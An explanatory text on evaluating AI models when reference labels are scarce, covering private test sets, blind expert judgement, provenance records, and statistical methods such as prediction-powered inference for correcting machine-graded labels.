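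Even an authentic date does not guarantee a human author. Years before ChatGPT, a program called Lsjbot created millions of short Wikipedia articles, mostly in Swedish, Cebuano and Waray, by filling templates from databases. The errors in these articles, however, need not resemble a language model's.

Archives also become less useful with time, because they do not cover later events and models may have memorised the text in training. Models cannot memorise an offline archive until someone scans it.

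### Private test sets

Benchmark builders can keep models from memorising test questions by having people write new ones and keeping them secret. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this with more than 1,000 school arithmetic problems, written without help from a language model to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public test. Several model families did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of memorisation.

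Test questions are hard to keep secret once testing begins, because an evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the questions to the company that runs it. ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on visual puzzles, therefore uses a "semi-private" set for commercial models and keeps another set for programs that run without internet access.

Scores can leak the answers. If a website reports the exact number of correct answers on a yes/no test with 1,000 questions, a participant can change one answer, resubmit and see whether the score rises or falls. Repeating this for every question reveals the whole key after 1,001 submissions. Limiting submissions and rounding the scores make this much harder.

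Outsiders cannot audit a secret answer key, and secrecy doesn't correct the key's mistakes or stop a question writer from consulting a chatbot. Outsiders also have to trust the benchmark's builder about who has access. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems by the research group Epoch AI, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch kept back a small set for independent testing.

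Private tests can cover any subject, but they are only as reliable as the people who write the answers.

### Blind expert judgement

For many questions, the best available reference is a blind label from an expert, but experts may disagree among themselves.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

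An agreement rate of 77% limits what the labels can measure. Suppose each label came from one expert, and all experts were equally accurate and made independent errors. Each would then pick the better proposal about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A model that always chose the better proposal would score only about 87%, because about 12 of the 92 pairs would be labelled incorrectly. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, they are less accurate than this calculation suggests. For some pairs, neither proposal may be better, and experts may disagree because they have different views of what matters.

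With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed on every one would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near 50% and a third scored lower.

Builders can get higher agreement by dropping difficult items. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes using at least three experts per item and excluding items with less than 60% agreement from the main score. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 170 of 172 human judgements (98.8%) supported the benchmark's labels. But that figure excludes answers where reviewers had no clear preference, and a filter had already removed questions on which the model judges did not all choose the labelled answer. Such filtering makes the answer key more reliable for the remaining items, but the test then gives little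 evidence of performance on close calls, where good judgement matters most.

### Records of origin

A record of origin shows where a file or label came from. Under C2PA, a standard developed by technology and media companies, a device or program attaches a record of how a file was made and edited, and signs that record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the record came from the holder of that key and that nobody has changed the signed content since.

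A camera or program can still sign something misleading. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon Z6III sign an image that did not come from an authentic capture, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. A camera can also take an authentic photograph of a fake picture on a screen.

Signed records are less informative for text. An annotator can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it in by hand, and the signature will show only which account or program saved the text. Copying the words into another document usually removes the record. A missing record proves nothing, because most text has never had one.

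A useful record for labels would include each annotator's first answer, the time and any suggestion on the screen. Signing the record promptly would make later changes detectable. Such records help honest builders show how they made a dataset and let others find labels that began as a model's suggestion, but they cannot show whether a label is correct.

### Which questions have a strong check

The strongest checks cover proofs, code and prediction. Even there, people have to make a decision that the check cannot make for them:

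| Question | Best available check | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Does this program work? | Tests with independently checked outputs | What the program should do |
| Where will the storm go? | Observed track | How to measure the error |
| What does this conversation mean? | Blind labels from people who know the context | Which readings are acceptable |
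| Is this summary good? | Blind ratings by experts | What makes a summary good |
| Is this comment toxic? | Blind labels from a varied panel | Whose views should count |

For the last three questions, the decision in the right-hand column is most of the answer, and a larger panel would not settle it.

Many practical tasks involve both questions that can be checked against measurements and questions that require judgement. A clinical trial can measure how many months a cancer drug adds to patients' lives, and an evaluator can check a model's claim against the result. To recommend the drug, the model also has to weigh those months against the side effects, and well-informed patients disagree about that trade-off.

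## Correcting machine labels with a small set of independent ones

Blind human labels are slow and expensive to collect, but an evaluator does not need one for every item. With a few hundred labels on randomly chosen items, the evaluator can estimate the average error in a model's labels and subtract it from the result computed from those labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named this approach and gave it a general form.

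### The corrected estimate

Suppose a model grades 10,000 answers from a chatbot and approves 82% of them. Annotators who have not seen its verdicts grade a random 400 of the same answers. The model approved 330 of those 400 (82.5%), but the annotators approve only 304 (76%). The model was too generous by 6.5 points on this sample, so the evaluator takes 6.5 points off the overall figure:

corrected share = 82% + (76% − 82.5%) = 75.5%

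The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, comes from both sets of labels:

standard error = √(variance of the differences ÷ number of human labels + variance of the machine labels ÷ number of machine labels)

The model and the annotators disagree on 48 of the 400 answers, or 12%. The model approved 37 that the annotators rejected and rejected 11 that they approved. The variance of the differences is 0.12 − 0.065², or 0.116, and the variance of the machine labels is 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.148. Together, these give the corrected estimate a standard error of 1.7 points. With the 400 human labels alone it would be 2.1 points, and an evaluator would need about 600 to reach 1.7.

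| Labels used | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machine labels | 82% | 81.2–82.8% |
| 400 human labels | 76% | 71.8–80.2% |
| Both | 75.5% | 72.1–78.9% |

The machine labels alone give by far the narrowest interval, but it lies entirely above the other estimates because it isn't corrected for the model's bias. Grading a million answers by machine instead of 10,000 would lower the standard error of the corrected estimate only from 1.74 to 1.70 points, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 human labels.

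For averages, this is the difference estimator that survey statisticians already used. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regressions and other quantities. A later version, PPI++, gives the machine labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7, which makes the result as precise as one from about 670 human labels.

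### Random, blind and valid labels

The method makes no assumptions about how good the model is, but it depends on the human labels, and the evaluator has to choose the items for humans to label at random from the set that the model graded. Suppose the model is too generous by 20 points on the fifth of the answers where it is least confident, and by about 3 points on the rest. If the annotators graded only the low-confidence answers, the corrected figure would be 62% instead of 75.5%. An evaluator can sample difficult items more heavily if the chance of choosing each item is known and the calculation accounts for it.

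Error rates from a different dataset are a poor substitute for such a sample. Guo used model graders to estimate the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images. When Guo corrected the graders' results with error rates from other sets of ImageNet images, the estimates ranged from 37% to 58%. With error rates measured against human labels, the estimate was 40%, close to the 36% calculated directly from the human labels.

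Annotators also have to label without seeing the machine labels, because anchoring on them shrinks the measured difference. The table shows the effect in the example if annotators accept the machine label on some of the answers where they would otherwise have disagreed.

| Disagreements on which annotators adopt the model's verdict | Measured difference | Corrected share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
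| None | 6.5 points | 75.5% | 1.7 points |
| Half | 3.25 points | 78.8% | 1.3 points |
| All | 0 | 82% | 0.4 points |

The standard error falls as the estimate gets worse, because fewer disagreements make the model look more accurate. The evaluator could not tell from the calculation that anything was wrong.

Finally, the annotators' labels have to be accurate, because the method estimates what the annotators would have said about all 10,000 answers, including their mistakes. If they and the model both approve eight false answers among the 400, the correction misses those eight, and the corrected share is 2 points too high.

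### Conclusions from uncorrected labels

Social scientists now often have models label texts, and the largest study of what happens without a correction comes from their field. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published work, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. It then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing statements than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported.

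Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and those from the smallest about 50%, compared with about 62% for conclusions drawn at random. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels produced a statistically significant difference for 26% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

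Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a few labels can change a result that is close to the significance threshold. The models are also old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But even accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.96 did so 16% of the time. A researcher who wanted a particular result could also try different models and prompts to get it. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference.

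In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time, even though the machine labels were 90% accurate. Errors distort results most when they are related to what the researcher is studying, for instance when a model mislabels one party's sentences more often than the other's.

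Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, is closely related to prediction-powered inference. It replaces each document's label with

predicted label + (expert label − predicted label) ÷ probability of selection

where the second part applies only to documents that an expert has labelled. The researcher then runs the regression on these adjusted labels. In the chatbot example, the probability of selection is 400 out of 10,000, or 0.04, so each difference counts 25 times. If the model's own verdicts serve as the predictions, the adjusted labels average 75.5%, the same as before. The formula also allows different probabilities for different documents, provided that the researcher knows them and none is zero.

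Baumann and colleagues tested this method and a similar one. Both greatly reduced false positives, but they missed many more real differences than uncorrected labels did, in some cases by 60 percentage points, partly because realistic margins of error make differences harder to detect. Surprisingly, human labels alone worked better. With just 100 of them, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected methods that used machine labels. With 1,000, the overall rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used machine labels.

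In theory, a correction with the best possible weight is at least as precise as human labels alone. But the researcher has to estimate the weight or the prediction model from the same few human labels, which adds noise. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found that the standard significance test for prediction-powered estimates can give too many false positives when the human sample is small, and proposed a more cautious test.

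Their main results, from a comparison of translation systems, are more encouraging. The data came from an annual translation competition, with human scores for every text. When GEMBA, a grader based on a language model, did all the scoring, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Correcting GEMBA's scores with human scores for a small sample raised this to nearly 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

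### Why a weak grader saves at most half

With unlimited machine labels and the best weight, a grader reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between its labels and the human ones. In the chatbot example, the correlation is 0.65, so the reduction is at most 42%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that machine grading can reduce the number of independent labels needed by at most half when the grader is no more accurate than the model it is grading. This is usually the case when a developer tests a model that is better than all existing ones.

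Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and the grader also makes 50 mistakes. If it catches all 50 wrong answers, its mistakes must be 50 correct answers that it rejected. If it catches only 30, it has missed 20, so it must have rejected 30 correct ones. Either way, half of its rejections are wrong. A grader that approves everything also makes 50 mistakes, so it is 95% accurate even though it catches no wrong answers.

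| Wrong answers caught (of 50) | Correct answers rejected | What 100 human labels are worth with the grader's help |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 190 |
| 30 | 30 | 137 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

Even the best case in the table falls just short of doubling the value of the human labels. Dorner and colleagues also prove that, for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased estimate can be more precise than the weighted correction, given a random sample of human labels and no model of which questions are difficult. The same limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the grader reports a probability instead of a verdict, though they did not prove it for every other method.

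In their experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, even leading models saved less than half the human labels when they graded one another. When they gave verdicts, they saved more than half only in grading the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When it gave probabilities instead, Llama 3.1 405B also saved slightly more than half in grading Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate.

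### When grading is easier than answering

The limit on the saving is higher when the grader makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades. With half as many mistakes, the saving could in principle reach three quarters. In the chatbot example, the grader disagrees with annotators on 12% of the answers while the chatbot fails on 24%, but the saving is well below three quarters because of the kind of errors the grader makes.

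Larger savings are realistic when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model's internal activity can predict that it will solve a mathematics problem, and used GPT-4o mini to mark the solutions against reference answers. On three test sets of 1,000 solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini agreed with human annotators 91% to 95% of the time. About half of the solutions were correct, so if the grader wrongly accepted as many solutions as it wrongly rejected, it could have saved roughly two thirds to four fifths of the human labels.

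Afzal and colleagues had only GPT-4o mini's labels for a second model, Mistral 7B, and they advise caution about those results. They could not assume that the error rates from Llama's solutions also applied to Mistral's, because a grader may make different mistakes on another model's work.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three model graders judge bug fixes by successive versions of a software agent on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and compared their verdicts with the results of the benchmark's tests. The graders were more likely to accept a fix that failed the tests if it came from a more capable agent. In eight of 60 comparisons, a grader's verdicts alone indicated an improvement that the test results could not establish. The tests have known faults, which may explain some of the disagreement.

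Li then corrected the newer version's score using the grader's error rates on the older version. This raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Li used the Rogan–Gladen formula, which is also used to estimate the prevalence of machine-written text. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders in suitable conditions. The formula divides by the grader's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. If that difference is 0.5 and a change in the grader's behaviour has shifted the approval rate by 3 points, the correction doubles the error to 6 points. Each new version therefore needs its own human labels.

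### Savings when comparing two versions

Developers often care less about a model's score than about whether a new version beats the old one. A grader usually saves less on that question, because two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there are few differences for it to detect. For a grader with the same error rates on both versions, and some further simplifying assumptions, Li derives

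extra value for a comparison = extra value for one version × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − e)

where r is the correlation between the two versions' results and e is the correlation between the grader's errors on them. Suppose a grader makes 100 human labels worth 150 when scoring one version, and r is 0.7. If its errors on the two versions are unrelated, the extra value falls from 50 labels to 15. If they correlate at 0.4, it falls to 25. In Li's data, with 80 labelled tasks, the graders narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%, which is about what nine more labelled tasks would have achieved.

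### Better sampling and more graders

Some recent methods try to use human labels more efficiently. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more human labels for the kinds of items where the model's ratings predict human ratings poorly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers chatbot rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next, so the votes are not a simple random sample.

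Such methods reduce the need for human labels only slightly when a grader often disagrees with people. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If people and GPT-5.2 each favored either side half the time, the correlation between their preferences would be 0.37, and about 13% fewer human labels would be needed. The study therefore uses a classifier trained to find the comparisons on which GPT-5.2 is likely to agree with people.

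Combining graders may help more. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) used labelled examples to calibrate 38 graders together, and found that their combined verdict was slightly more accurate than that of a smaller panel made up of the best grader from each of nine model families. A panel could more than halve the number of human labels needed to evaluate a new model if it made fewer mistakes than that model. Errors that all the graders share would still limit the panel.

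*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) corrects machine labels without any human labels, using at least three imperfect sets of labels. It assumes that the sets' errors are independent of each other after accounting for features of each item, such as its difficulty. This assumption is weaker than Hui and Walter's, but it may still be too strong for leading models, since difficulty explained little of the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found.
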